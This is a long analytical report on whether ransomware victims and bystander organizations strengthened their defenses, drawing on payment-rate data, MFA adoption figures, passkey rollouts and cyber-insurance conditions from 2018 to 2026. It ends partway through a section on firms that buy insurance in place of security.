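The UK government's annual breaches survey covers a broader range of incidents, about a third of them phishing. From 2018 to 2020, 722 firms and charities described what they had done after their most disruptive incident. Only about 4% said they had increased security spending. Increases were modestly more likely after incidents that cost more. The survey recorded costs on a 12-step scale, with each step roughly three times as high as the one before. One step up raised the odds of extra spending by about 27%, which would turn a 4% chance into a 5% chance.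 Cost seemed to matter more when an outsider, such as a customer or a bank, had discovered the breach, but the evidence is borderline.

These figures look very different from the Bank of Italy's, in which 81% of attacked firms said they had strengthened their defenses, but the two surveys asked different questions. A firm can strengthen its defenses without increasing its budget, for example by changing a setting or warning staff. Most victims probably make some change, but few spend much on it. That could mean cheap improvements were available, or that victims settled for token changes.

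Company accounts show that ransomware hurts the firms it hits. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, examined 338 incidents at US public companies between 2014 and 2025, comparing each company with a similar one. Three quarters after a company disclosed a data breach, its liabilities were about 13% higher than they would otherwise have been, and its assets about 7% higher. After ransomware, there was no clear rise in either, but operating income fell three and four quarters later.

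Mutallimov and colleagues conclude that data breaches lead firms to raise money and invest in repairs and better systems, while ransomware mainly disrupts business. But the 13% rise in liabilities after data breaches is too large to be mostly security spending. The typical company in the sample had liabilities of about $2.6 billion, so the rise is more than $300 million. Legal costs or unrelated growth may account for much of it.

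For the same reason, the lack of visible investment after ransomware doesn't contradict Hajizada and colleagues. A company this size could double its security budget without noticeably changing its total assets. The estimates are also imprecise. Two quarters after a ransomware attack, the change in assets could be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 10% rise.

Organizations may also relax their defenses when attacks seem less frequent. The CyberWire's *Ransomware trends 2022* covers a security vendor's survey in which 76% of organizations said they raised security budgets only after suffering a ransomware attack. The share with a ransomware protection budget fell from 93% in the previous year's survey to 68%, and the share with an incident response plan fell from 94% to 71%. Drops this large in one year may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

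### Are fewer victims paying?

A victim that can restore its systems from backups has less reason to pay, so the share of victims who pay is an indirect measure of preparedness. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion and negotiate with attackers, has tracked this share among its own cases since 2019. Its *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023) reports that the share fell from 85% in early 2019 to 37% in late 2022. By the second quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 19%, the lowest on record.

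Other sources disagree about both the level and the trend. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* report rates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, surveys organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees and gives the share that paid among those whose data attackers had encrypted (scrambled so that the owner can't use it).

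| Year | Coveware's cases | Chainalysis | Sophos, victims with encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | | |
| 2020 | | | 26% |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% | 46% |
| 2023 | | 72% | 46% |
| 2024 | 25–36% | 63% | 56% |
| 2025 | 20–27% | 28% | 49% |
| 2026 | 19–23% | | 48% |

Chainalysis, Coveware and Sophos all show a decline since 2024, but they clearly describe different victims. The median payment was about $60,000 in Chainalysis's data for 2025, $150,000 in Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, and $769,000 in Sophos's latest survey.

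The long decline in Coveware's payment rate may overstate how much victims' behavior changed. In 2019, a company that called in a ransom negotiator may already have been inclined to pay. Today's cases also include many in which attackers only stole data, and only 15% of those victims paid in the second quarter of 2026. But the growth in theft-only cases explains just a small part of the decline. About 42% of cases that quarter involved encryption or other disruption. If all the rest were theft-only, about a quarter of the victims whose systems were disrupted paid, far below the 76% of victims who paid in 2019.

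Chainalysis reports that the share of ransomware incidents leading to a payment dropped suddenly to 28% in 2025, but the real drop was probably smaller. Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) reported that less than half of recorded incidents in 2024 had led to a payment. Chainalysis now puts the 2024 rate at about 63%. If the company also finds more payments for 2025, the 28% figure will rise.

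Sophos's payment figures leave out organizations that stopped the attack before the attackers encrypted any data. Attackers encrypted data in 76% of attacks in the 2023 survey, 50% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Multiplying these rates by the shares that paid gives the share of all attacked organizations that paid to recover encrypted data. That share fell from 35% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, mostly because organizations stopped more attacks before encryption.

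Backups contributed less than is usually claimed. Among victims whose data was encrypted, the share that restored it from backups rose from 56% in 2020 to 73% in 2022, fell to 54% in 2025 and rose again to 66% in 2026. The net gain was ten points in six years, even though every organization had reason to improve its backups during that time. At least 14% of victims in the latest survey both used backups and paid the ransom.

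### Total payments have hardly fallen

A lower payment rate reduces criminals' income only if the number of attacks and the size of ransoms don't rise to make up for it. Chainalysis estimates total ransom payments, but its first estimate for a year is always too low because it keeps identifying more of the accounts that criminals use. Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down* quotes the company's warning about this. Chainalysis's estimate for 2021 rose from $602 million to $766 million within a year, and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* later put it at $983 million.

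| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | About $900 million expected |

Ransomware payments barely changed between 2024 and 2025, judging by the first estimate for each year. News reports in early 2026 said payments had fallen 8%, but that figure compares the first estimate for 2025 with a later one for 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives both estimates for 2024. Organizations had spent five years preparing better and refusing more firmly to pay, but the 2025 total was only somewhat below those of the original surge in 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

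One reason is that gangs attack more organizations. They named nearly 8,000 victims on their websites in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 in the first half of 2026, up 45% on a year earlier. Because gangs mainly name victims who haven't paid, these counts also rise when more victims refuse to pay. But in Coveware's figures, the share refusing rose only from about 70% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. That would increase the number of named victims by only about 9%.

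Ransoms are also a small part of the loss. In Sophos's latest survey, recovering from an attack cost an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, 11% more than a year earlier.

### Attackers turned to stealing data

Backups let a victim restore encrypted files, but they don't help against a threat to publish stolen ones. Coveware by Veeam found data theft in 76% of cases in the second quarter of 2026, while the share with encryption or other disruption fell from 58% to 42% in one quarter. Theft is also harder to notice than encryption, because attackers can copy files with ordinary transfer tools.

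The shift may be smaller across all victims. In Sophos's survey, attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16% of attacks and used extortion without encryption in only 2%. Organizations that call in Coveware may face more serious extortion than most, and some of Sophos's respondents may not know what the attackers took.

Victims pay less often when attackers steal their data than when they encrypt it, partly because victims have learned that paying to have stolen data deleted does little to protect them. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found that the gang still had data from victims who had paid, despite promising to delete it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026. Attackers stole customer data from the software company Klue, which reportedly paid to have it deleted,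 but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the victims.

Refusing to pay thieves for a worthless promise not to leak stolen data is sensible, but it doesn't make an organization harder to attack. The thieves still have the data, and customers may suffer if it leaks. A falling payment rate therefore overstates the drop in residual loss.

A few victims still pay a great deal. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose 176% in one quarter to $1.9 million, while the median halved. The main reason was a group called Silent Ransom, which steals confidential files from prominent law firms. Its members phone employees and pose as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. Backups and prompt patching would not stop these thefts.

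### Better defense or better policing?

Coveware credited the decline in payments up to 2022 to investment in security after high-profile attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline, and to the FBI's decision to focus on helping victims and raising criminals' costs as well as making arrests. It expected lower profits to drive criminals out of business, which would reduce attacks and payments further. Instead, total payments more than doubled in 2023 to the highest level on record.

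Ransom payments fell 42% in 2022 and then rose 120% in 2023. Organizations can't have gained and lost protection that quickly, so the swings must come largely from what criminals and the police were doing. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* attributes part of the 2022 dip to police action against Hive, a major ransomware group, and part of the 2023 rise to many new attackers using rented ransomware. Meanwhile, the share of victims who paid in Coveware's cases kept falling, from 41% in 2022 to 28% in early 2024, which suggests a slower change among victims themselves.

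Payments fell again in 2024, by 29%, after the police operation against LockBit. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranks LockBit 35th among ransomware groups, down from first a year earlier. But other groups recruited its affiliates, as happened after earlier police operations. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* found that the ten largest groups' share of named victims fell from 68% in early 2024 to 57% in late 2025, then rose to 71% in early 2026. Police action against ransomware, like the botnet takedowns, has disrupted attackers temporarily without removing them.

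Police action and sanctions can also lower the payment rate without any improvement in security. The police operation against LockBit gave victims a reason not to trust gangs. When the US government sanctions a gang or its leader, a victim that pays may be breaking the law. The payment rate therefore can't show how much organizations' own efforts achieved.

The share of attacks that end in encryption is a better measure of defense, since sanctions and distrust of gangs don't affect whether an intruder manages to encrypt data. That share fell from 76% to 56% in three years, which is the clearest sign that organizations as a whole became better protected, although the figures were self-reported to a company that sells security products. Insurers' new conditions may have contributed to the fall.

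Attackers still have easy targets, however. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group used a single flaw to attack record numbers of mostly medium-sized companies in July and August 2025. Its attacks were cheap and its demands relatively low, but its victims paid more often than average. In 2026, Coveware still found that smaller organizations were more likely to be breached through unpatched flaws and poorly protected remote access, while large ones faced more attacks that relied on deceiving staff. Seven years after ransomware began to surge, many smaller organizations still lacked the basic controls that would have kept these intruders out.

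## Did major breaches lead organizations to adopt multi-factor authentication?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is probably the best single test of whether organizations have inexpensive security improvements available and make them. Microsoft includes MFA in every version of its login service for businesses, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), so many organizations can turn it on without buying anything. Three of the most publicized breaches since 2021 began with stolen passwords for accounts that lacked MFA.

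In May 2021, a ransomware gang used an old remote-access account to break into Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline down for nearly a week. In February 2024, another gang broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the US health system. For weeks, pharmacies and hospitals struggled to get paid, and the attackers stole data on about 190 million people. That spring, criminals logged in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores data for other companies. Investigators notified roughly 165 organizations that the criminals might have accessed their data.

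If news like this persuades bystanders to add cheap protection, MFA use should have grown faster after each breach.

### How much MFA helps

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much MFA protected Microsoft's business accounts. Many victims change their password without telling anyone, so Microsoft can't count compromised accounts directly. Its specialists reviewed a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers scaled up the confirmed cases to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.01% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.2% lower rate.

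Organizations that turn on MFA are probably more careful in other ways too, which may explain part of that difference. But Meyer and colleagues also examined 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had the password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, while Microsoft's login app failed in just under 1%.

Microsoft (2025) still put the reduction in risk from multi-factor authentication above 99% in its *Digital Defense Report*. More than 97% of the attacks on accounts that it detected from April to June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Automated guesses take almost no effort and nearly always fail, so other methods probably account for a larger share of successful break-ins than of attempts. But stolen and guessed passwords matter a great deal to ransomware gangs, which often buy access from brokers. The report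 cites data from Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, showing that these brokers relied on login credentials for 80% of their break-ins.

MFA protects an organization less if some accounts lack it, because an intruder may need only one account. Suppose an organization has 1,000 accounts that face the average risks Meyer and colleagues estimated, and that compromises occur independently. Without MFA, at least one account would almost certainly be compromised over the five months of the study. The chance falls to about 8% with MFA on every account, but only to about 66% with MFA on 900 of them.

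In November 2023, Russian government hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that lacked MFA, and used the account to reach the email of the company's senior executives.

### The adoption curve

Companies that run login services can see how many accounts use MFA, but they also have an interest in promoting it. Microsoft's figures for business accounts go back furthest. Practical 365's *Talking Secure Systems at TEC 2022* reports that the share of these accounts with MFA rose from 1.8% in 2018 to 26.6% in September 2022. The Record's *Microsoft says MFA adoption remains low, only 22% among enterprise customers* gives 22% for 2021. VentureBeat's *Microsoft dangerous mismatch in security battle due to slow MFA adoption* makes clear that this is a share of accounts, not companies.

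Microsoft (2023) found that 28% of users had logged in with MFA at least once in December 2022, after six years of "relentlessly advocating" it. The share had reached 38% by February 2024, according to Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts*. Microsoft's 2024 annual report put it at 41%, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate*. *Synced passkeys and high assurance account recovery* (Patel, 2025) gives the latest share as "almost half".

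| Date | Microsoft business accounts with MFA | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.8% | |
| May 2021 | | Colonial Pipeline |
| 2021 | 22% | |
| September 2022 | 26.6% | |
| December 2022 | 28% | |
| Early February 2024 | 38% | |
| Late February 2024 | | Change Healthcare |
| April–June 2024 | | Snowflake's customers |
| 2024 annual report | 41% | |
| 2025 annual report | Almost half | |

MFA use did not grow faster after the 2024 breaches. It rose by about eight percentage points a year between September 2022 and early February 2024, and by roughly six to eight points a year from then until 2025, depending on which month the latest figure describes.

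The effect of the Colonial Pipeline attack is harder to judge from these numbers. The only earlier figure is from 2018, so the 22% for 2021 could include a jump in the months after the attack. Any such jump didn't start a lasting acceleration, because growth over the following year was about six points, close to the annual average since 2018. Growth did pick up in 2023, more than 18 months after the attack.

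Microsoft may also have changed its measure, which could hide small bends in the trend. Some of its figures count accounts with MFA, and others count users who logged in with it during a month. Estimates in Meyer and colleagues' study imply that about half of all business accounts had MFA set up in mid-2022, nearly twice the share Microsoft announced that September. The gap may be due to many users having registered a phone number but rarely having to use it.

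Okta, which sells login services to employers, has monthly data going back to October 2019. Its customers have already chosen to pay for login security, so they use MFA more than most organizations. In *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, Liu (2025) found that 70% of these customers' users had logged in with MFA in January 2025, after a "mostly steady annual increase since 2020", a period that includes the Colonial Pipeline breach.

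The pandemic, not a breach, caused the one sharp rise in MFA use that Okta saw. Okta's *Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) describes a 15% rise within a few months in 2020, when employees had to work from home. Employers could move quickly when their staff needed to log in from outside the office. They had most of the same tools and know-how a year later, when the Colonial Pipeline attack gave them another reason to adopt MFA.

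The year to January 2025 included both the Change Healthcare and Snowflake breaches. MFA use among Okta's customers rose by only two percentage points in the Americas, where Change Healthcare operates, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It rose by seven points in the Asia-Pacific region, which Liu attributes to stronger regulation and growing awareness.

Healthcare organizations may have responded to the breach, but the evidence is weak. MFA use in healthcare and pharmaceuticals rose from 70% to 74%, one of the larger increases of any industry. But MFA use in retail rose from 43% to 52% in the same year, before the wave of attacks on large retailers in spring 2025. Retail also had more room to improve. Even if the breach explains the whole increase in healthcare, it led only about one in seven of the users who lacked MFA to adopt it.

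About a third of the Microsoft business accounts that lacked MFA in 2021 had it by 2025. Microsoft's goal is more than 80% adoption. If adoption levels off at 80%, it got halfway from its 2021 level to that ceiling around the end of 2025, about four and a half years after the Colonial Pipeline breach. Emergency patching after Heartbleed took days by comparison. Even the four-and-a-half-year figure overstates the effect of Colonial Pipeline, because MFA use was already rising before the breach.

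Among Okta's customers, the more employees an organization has, the smaller the share of them who use MFA. In DSIT's survey, large UK businesses were the most likely to have two-factor login. These findings are compatible because DSIT asks whether a firm uses two-factor login for any network or application, and a large firm can say yes while most of its staff still log in with just a password.

### Leaving the choice to users

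Adoption grew slowly even though attacks were common. In early 2020, Microsoft's head of identity security, Alex Weinert, estimated that attackers compromised about 0.5% of business accounts every month. At that rate, an organization with 10,000 users would have 50 accounts compromised a month (The Register, 2020). In September 2022, still only 34% of administrators' accounts had MFA, although an intruder with one of these accounts can change settings for the whole organization.

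Consumers adopted multi-factor authentication far more slowly. Twitter reported that 2.3% of active accounts used two-factor login in the second half of 2020, and 2.6% a year later. Most of those users relied on text messages, the weakest common method. In July 2020, hijackers had used Twitter's internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other celebrities. Two-factor login would not have protected the victims, and the publicity doesn't seem to have persuaded many other users to adopt it.

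### Changing the default

In October 2021, Google announced that it would turn on two-step login for another 150 million people by the end of the year. In February 2022, it reported that it had done so and that compromises of those accounts had fallen by half. That drop is much smaller than the 99% in Microsoft's study, probably because Google was already asking for extra proof when a login looked suspicious.

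Microsoft had started with its own consumer accounts. It required their owners to register a second way to prove their identity, and asked for it when a login looked risky. Microsoft credits these checks with a sixfold fall in the rate of compromise between 2014 and 2019. By 2022, according to Weinert, attackers were 50 times less likely to compromise a consumer account than a business account. Business accounts are more valuable to attackers, which explains some of the gap. But Microsoft set the rules for consumers, while companies set their own, and many chose weaker protection than Microsoft gave consumers for free.

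In late 2019, Microsoft began giving new business customers a similar package, called security defaults, which turns on MFA unless the customer opts out. Microsoft later extended the package to existing customers that had never changed their security settings, as Weinert announced in 2022. The company expected this to protect another 60 million accounts.

Microsoft's *Journey to Zero Trust* says that organizations with security defaults suffer 79% less compromise than its business customers as a whole. This comparison is hard to interpret. Organizations with the defaults tend to be small, so attackers may target them less, but many of the customers they are compared with already use MFA.

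Like the Windows firewall, security defaults helped organizations that would not have acted on their own. But MFA use among business accounts grew by 25 percentage points between 2018 and 2022, and security defaults account for only about six of those points. Larger organizations often have custom settings and old software that make it risky for a supplier to change how everyone logs in, so most of the growth depended on decisions by individual organizations, which together added less than five points a year.

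### Making it compulsory

Mandates produced the highest adoption. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, announced in May 2022 that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. About one in six active users had it at the time. From March 2023, GitHub notified contributors in groups and gave each group 45 days to enroll. It later reported that about 95% of the contributors notified that year had enrolled.

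After a highly public wave of thefts from its customers, Snowflake tightened its MFA rules in steps. In July 2024, it let administrators require MFA for all of their users, and in October it made MFA the default for people using newly created customer accounts. In December, it announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, but it later extended the schedule into 2026. Even after the thefts, Snowflake thought its customers needed well over a year to change how they logged in.

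Microsoft made MFA compulsory for administrators one system at a time. According to iphase blog's *Passkeys personal phone MFA update* (2026), it fully enforced the rule in the main web-based control panels in March 2025, in command-line tools in October 2025, and in the Microsoft 365 admin center on February 9, 2026. Administrators can still use the command-line tools to view information without MFA, but not to change anything. Okta introduced a similar rule in 2024, and Liu reports that all of its customers' administrators were using MFA by August 2025.

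| How adoption rose | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Twitter accounts | From 2.3% to 2.6% in a year |
| Mostly voluntary | Microsoft business accounts | From 22% to almost half in about four years |
| Default | Google accounts chosen for enrollment | More than 150 million in about four months |
| Mandate | GitHub contributors notified in 2023 | About 95% enrolled |
| Mandate | Administrators of Okta's customers | 100% by August 2025 |

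The groups differ in ways that make mandates look more effective. Programmers and administrators find MFA easier to set up than most people do. A company that locks out everyone without MFA will also have 100% adoption among those who can still log in, even if some users leave. But the differences in the table are too large for these factors to explain most of them.

A mandate can also work inside a large company. In November 2023, after Chinese hackers read US officials' email through its systems, Microsoft started a company-wide security program. By April 2025, 92% of its employees' accounts used phishing-resistant MFA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft has unusual resources, but it had spent years failing to persuade most of its customers to use any MFA.

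Breaches therefore did lead to more MFA, mostly by prompting action from a few suppliers that control how millions of people log in, rather than by persuading organizations that had not been breached. GitHub required MFA after a series of attacks in 2021 in which criminals took over programmers' accounts and inserted malicious code into widely used software. Snowflake and Microsoft acted after attacks on their own customers or systems. Insurers were also starting to demand MFA in these years, so it is harder to attribute the remaining growth to organizations' own concern about attacks.

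### The rule that followed Change Healthcare

The US government was slower than the suppliers. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services published a proposal to rewrite the security rule under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health data. Higgins and Hafkey (2026) write in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* that the new rule would require MFA, along with encryption, an inventory of equipment, vulnerability scans every six months and a test attack every year. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

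The department had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved the date to July 2027 in its latest agenda and reclassified the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long-term actions". These dates are projections, and the department could still change or drop the rule.

The proposed HIPAA security rule was still pending in November 2026. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents makers of medical-records software, objects that the rule would make healthcare organizations follow "authoritative" advice on passwords without specifying whose advice counts. The association wants the Department of Health and Human Services to name the sources and has called for a new proposal.

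If the department keeps to its new date, it will issue the rule almost three and a half years after the attack on Change Healthcare. Under the proposal, organizations would then have about eight months to comply, so most wouldn't have to use MFA until 2028. A rule that required only MFA might have passed sooner. The department gave healthcare organizations more reasons to object by adding many expensive duties.

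### Attackers' replies and the move to passkeys

While organizations were slowly adopting MFA, attackers were learning to get around it. One way is to steal the token that a website gives a user's browser after login, which lets the attacker take over the session without logging in. In Microsoft's data for spring 2025, token theft by malware made up 2.4% of attacks on accounts. Another 0.2% used a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code on to the real site and then captures the token. These shares are small, but both methods can defeat MFA, which password guessing alone usually can't do.

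Attackers who already have a password can also send login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. Weinert said in 2022 that 1% of users approve such a request without thinking. If attackers sent a single request to each of 300 employees whose passwords had leaked, the chance that at least one employee would approve it would be about 95%. Microsoft's app can prevent most of these mistakes by making the user pick or enter a number shown on the login screen.

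Other attackers call an organization's help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask the staff to reset the login. This works no matter how secure the original login method is.

A passkey is a secret key that a phone or computer stores and unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It only works on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't steal anything useful. Passkeys are also easier to use. Patel reports that 95% of consumers' attempts to log in to Microsoft with a passkey succeed, compared with 30% for older methods, and that using one is 14 times faster than entering a password and a code. If businesses see similar time savings, passkeys would remove much of the daily time burden that led Herley to defend users who ignore security advice.

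Adoption of phishing-resistant login methods is still at an early stage. In 2023, fewer than 4% of Okta's users had used one, according to Okta's *New report reveals trends in secure sign-in* (2023). Liu's figures, calculated slightly differently, show a rise from 8.6% in January 2024 to 14% a year later. By then 70% of users had some form of MFA, so about four in five MFA users still relied entirely on methods that attackers can phish.

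Microsoft began making passkeys the default for business accounts on September 1, 2026, without waiting for customers to switch on their own (Microsoft, 2026). On February 1, 2027, it will stop sending login codes by text message and phone call. Organizations that still want these codes will have to pay another company to send them, and users who rely on Microsoft's codes will have to register a passkey before they can log in. Microsoft cites faster and more convincing AI-assisted phishing as one reason for the change.

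Some organizations that added protection after the Colonial Pipeline attack will therefore have to replace it less than six years later. Organizations that adopted text-message codes in 2021 did reduce their risk in the meantime, and the codes still appear to stop most attacks, according to Microsoft's figures. But delay does more harm when a control loses value while organizations are adopting it, because late adopters get fewer years of benefit.

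Passkeys don't stop some of the attackers' methods. Malware can still steal a token after the user has logged in with a passkey, and a help desk can still give an impostor a new passkey. To deal with impostors, Microsoft now offers to compare a selfie with the photo on the user's government ID. Passkeys come free with every Entra ID account, but organizations pay for each of these ID checks.

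## Do insurers make defenders respond faster?

Insurers began to demand MFA while organizations were still adopting it slowly on their own. An insurer pays for attacks on all of its customers, so it can spot a rise in losses that most customers haven't noticed and push them to act before they become victims.

Suppose a firm suffers a serious attack once every 20 years on average. If attacks triple, the firm still has an almost even chance of going five years without one, and it may never realize its risk has changed. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would see claims rise from about 500 a year to 1,500.

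### How an insurer can put pressure on a bystander

Insurance by itself gives customers less reason to protect themselves, because the insurer pays for much of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier worked example, after attacks have risen tenfold, the firm does best without insurance by spending $607,000 a year on security, which leaves an expected loss of $707,000. If a policy covers 80% of any loss and costs the same however secure the firm is, the firm does best by spending only $216,000. The expected loss rises to $1.6 million, most of which the insurer pays.

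The insurer can undo this by tying the premium to security. If the premium fell by a dollar for every dollar of expected claims the firm prevented, the firm would go back to spending $607,000. Insurance raises spending above that only if the firm had underestimated its risk or neglected its security, as many bystanders do.

Refusing to sell a policy is usually a stronger threat than charging more for it. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for insurance, and MFA would cost it $15,000 a year in staff time. A 10% discount for using MFA saves only $2,000, so the firm won't add it. If every insurer requires MFA, the firm has to add it or go uninsured.

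Discounts, conditions and refusals all depend on the insurer knowing how secure the customer is. In *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) used interviews and a workshop to gather the views of 96 people, including brokers, security specialists and the underwriters who decide which customers an insurer accepts and on what terms. Insurers assessed security mainly through questionnaires and automated external scans of customers' systems, and many participants distrusted both.

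Insurers' questionnaires often asked whether a firm had a control, not whether it worked. One insurer accepted only customers with backup procedures, but one of those customers hadn't made a backup for 18 months. Another firm truthfully reported that all its machines had software to detect and block intruders, but nobody had ever switched it from learning mode to blocking mode.

Insurers' scans also raised false alarms. One scan led to an urgent warning that a company was at very high risk of ransomware. The scan had found a training network that the company had left open on purpose, and had missed everything else.

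Most policies bring in too little money to pay for better security checks. One incident responder told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security assessment costs at least £15,000, and that most organizations' policies don't cost much more than that. Small firms' premiums are far lower. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that the average standalone US cyber policy cost $2,287 in 2025. Cyber cover added to another business policy cost an average of $151, which is too little to pay for an inspection or allow much of a discount.

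### The cycle of 2019 to 2022

Tanium's *Ransomware is battering the cyber insurance industry* cites the rating agency Fitch's finding that cyber claims had doubled every year for three years by 2021, an eightfold rise. The number of US policyholders also doubled between 2016 and 2020, so claims per policyholder rose less, roughly fivefold. Ransomware was involved in 75% of claims in the first half of 2021.

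An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it pays out in claims. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, put the loss ratio for US cyber insurance at about 45% in 2019 and 68% in 2020. Insurers also pay staff and brokers out of premiums, so a ratio of 68% leaves little or no profit.

Price increases followed. The insurance broker Marsh tracks how much more customers pay when they renew a policy than they paid a year earlier. Its index for US cyber insurance shows these increases:

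| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35% | 56% | 96% | 130% |
| 2022 | 110% | 79% | 48% | 28% |

A firm that renewed its policy every December would have paid almost three times as much in 2022 as in 2020.

Insurers introduced conditions at about the same time. In mid-2021, Schneier (2021), in *Insurance and Ransomware*, quoted a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. It argued that market forces alone were not enough and that insurers should set minimum security standards. Mott and colleagues held their interviews shortly before an update to Cyber Essentials, apparently the one in January 2022. By then, underwriters could recite much the same list from memory:

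- MFA, on all accounts or at least for remote access
- secure offline backups
- regular patching
- limits on remote control of computers
- networks divided into separate parts
- software that detects and responds to intruders on individual machines

This suggests that MFA and offline backups became standard conditions during 2021.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware begins to surge | 2019 | |
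| The US loss ratio jumps | 2020 | About a year |
| Annual price increases pass 50% | Spring 2021 | Six to 12 months |
| MFA and offline backups are standard conditions | Late 2021 | About six months |
| Nearly all policyholders have faced the conditions | Late 2022 | About a year |

The last delay occurs because most policies run for a year. If renewals are spread evenly, half of policyholders face new conditions within six months and the rest within 12. Insurers took roughly two and a half years to respond to the ransomware surge with new conditions, and another year to apply them to all policyholders. That is much slower than emergency patching, but faster than organizations were adopting MFA on their own.

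Some insurers were looking for ways to act between renewals. One underwriter told Mott and colleagues that an insurer could notify a customer of a serious new flaw in the customer's systems and set a deadline for patching it. A customer that missed the deadline would lose some or all of its cover for attacks that used the flaw. After Heartbleed, emails from researchers who had no power over the recipients still got more operators to start patching. A warning backed by the threat of losing cover should work better, provided the insurer's scan has found the right machines.

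### Did the conditions make organizations safer?

Participants in Mott and colleagues' study believed that insurers had forced customers to adopt better controls. One said that customers "ultimately aren't going to do anything" unless they know they will be reimbursed. These accounts are good evidence that insurers demanded more, but weaker evidence that customers' security improved, because many of the participants worked in insurance and the study did not measure security before and after the demands.

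MFA figures are a rough test of whether insurers' conditions changed behavior widely. If they had, MFA use should have grown faster from late 2021, but neither Microsoft's nor Okta's figures show this over the following year. In the UK, the share of businesses with controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas fell between early 2021 and the 2023 survey.

Insurers' conditions may still have affected the organizations that faced them. An insurer that requires MFA only for remote access can make a company much safer while leaving most of its accounts unchanged. Many organizations also faced no conditions. Only 43% of UK businesses had any cyber insurance in 2022, according to a UK government survey cited by Mott and colleagues. They add that the tougher market may not yet have reached the smallest customers.

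Other organizations couldn't buy insurance however secure they were. Participants said insurers avoided sectors including schools, hospitals, airlines, manufacturers and public bodies. One broker said that finding cover for new clients in these sectors had become almost impossible, "even when they're best in class". Insurers that refuse hospitals regardless of their security give them no reason to add MFA. Losing insurance may still have pushed some organizations to do more. Another broker described insurance as "quite a crutch" for councils and police authorities that had failed to invest in security for years.

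Loss ratios are also poor evidence that insured firms became safer. The US ratio later fell below 50%, but higher prices alone could explain that. When premiums rise by 130% and claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 68% drops to 30%.

S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* (2026) gives insurers more credit, attributing the industry's continuing profits partly to the controls insurers enforce and to customers' own investment in security. But it also says that insurers have dropped or repriced their worst customers. That makes an insurer's portfolio safer without improving any organization's security.

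Insurance may also attract attackers. A member of the REvil ransomware gang told an interviewer that insured organizations were "one of the tastiest morsels". *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a later RUSI report by MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, calls the claim that gangs deliberately target insured organizations overstated. The same seven researchers produced Mott's study. If the report is right, insurance affects how victims recover more than whom attackers choose.

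### Do firms buy insurance instead of defense?

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) argues that some listed US firms use insurance as a substitute for security. The study infers which firms are insured from their annual reports, counting a firm as insured if its report explicitly says it has cyber insurance or uses a cybersecurity term within ten words of "insurance". By this measure, firms had insurance in 35% of observations. The study combines this measure with ratings from October 2022 to October 2023 by SecurityScorecard, a company that scans organizations from outside.

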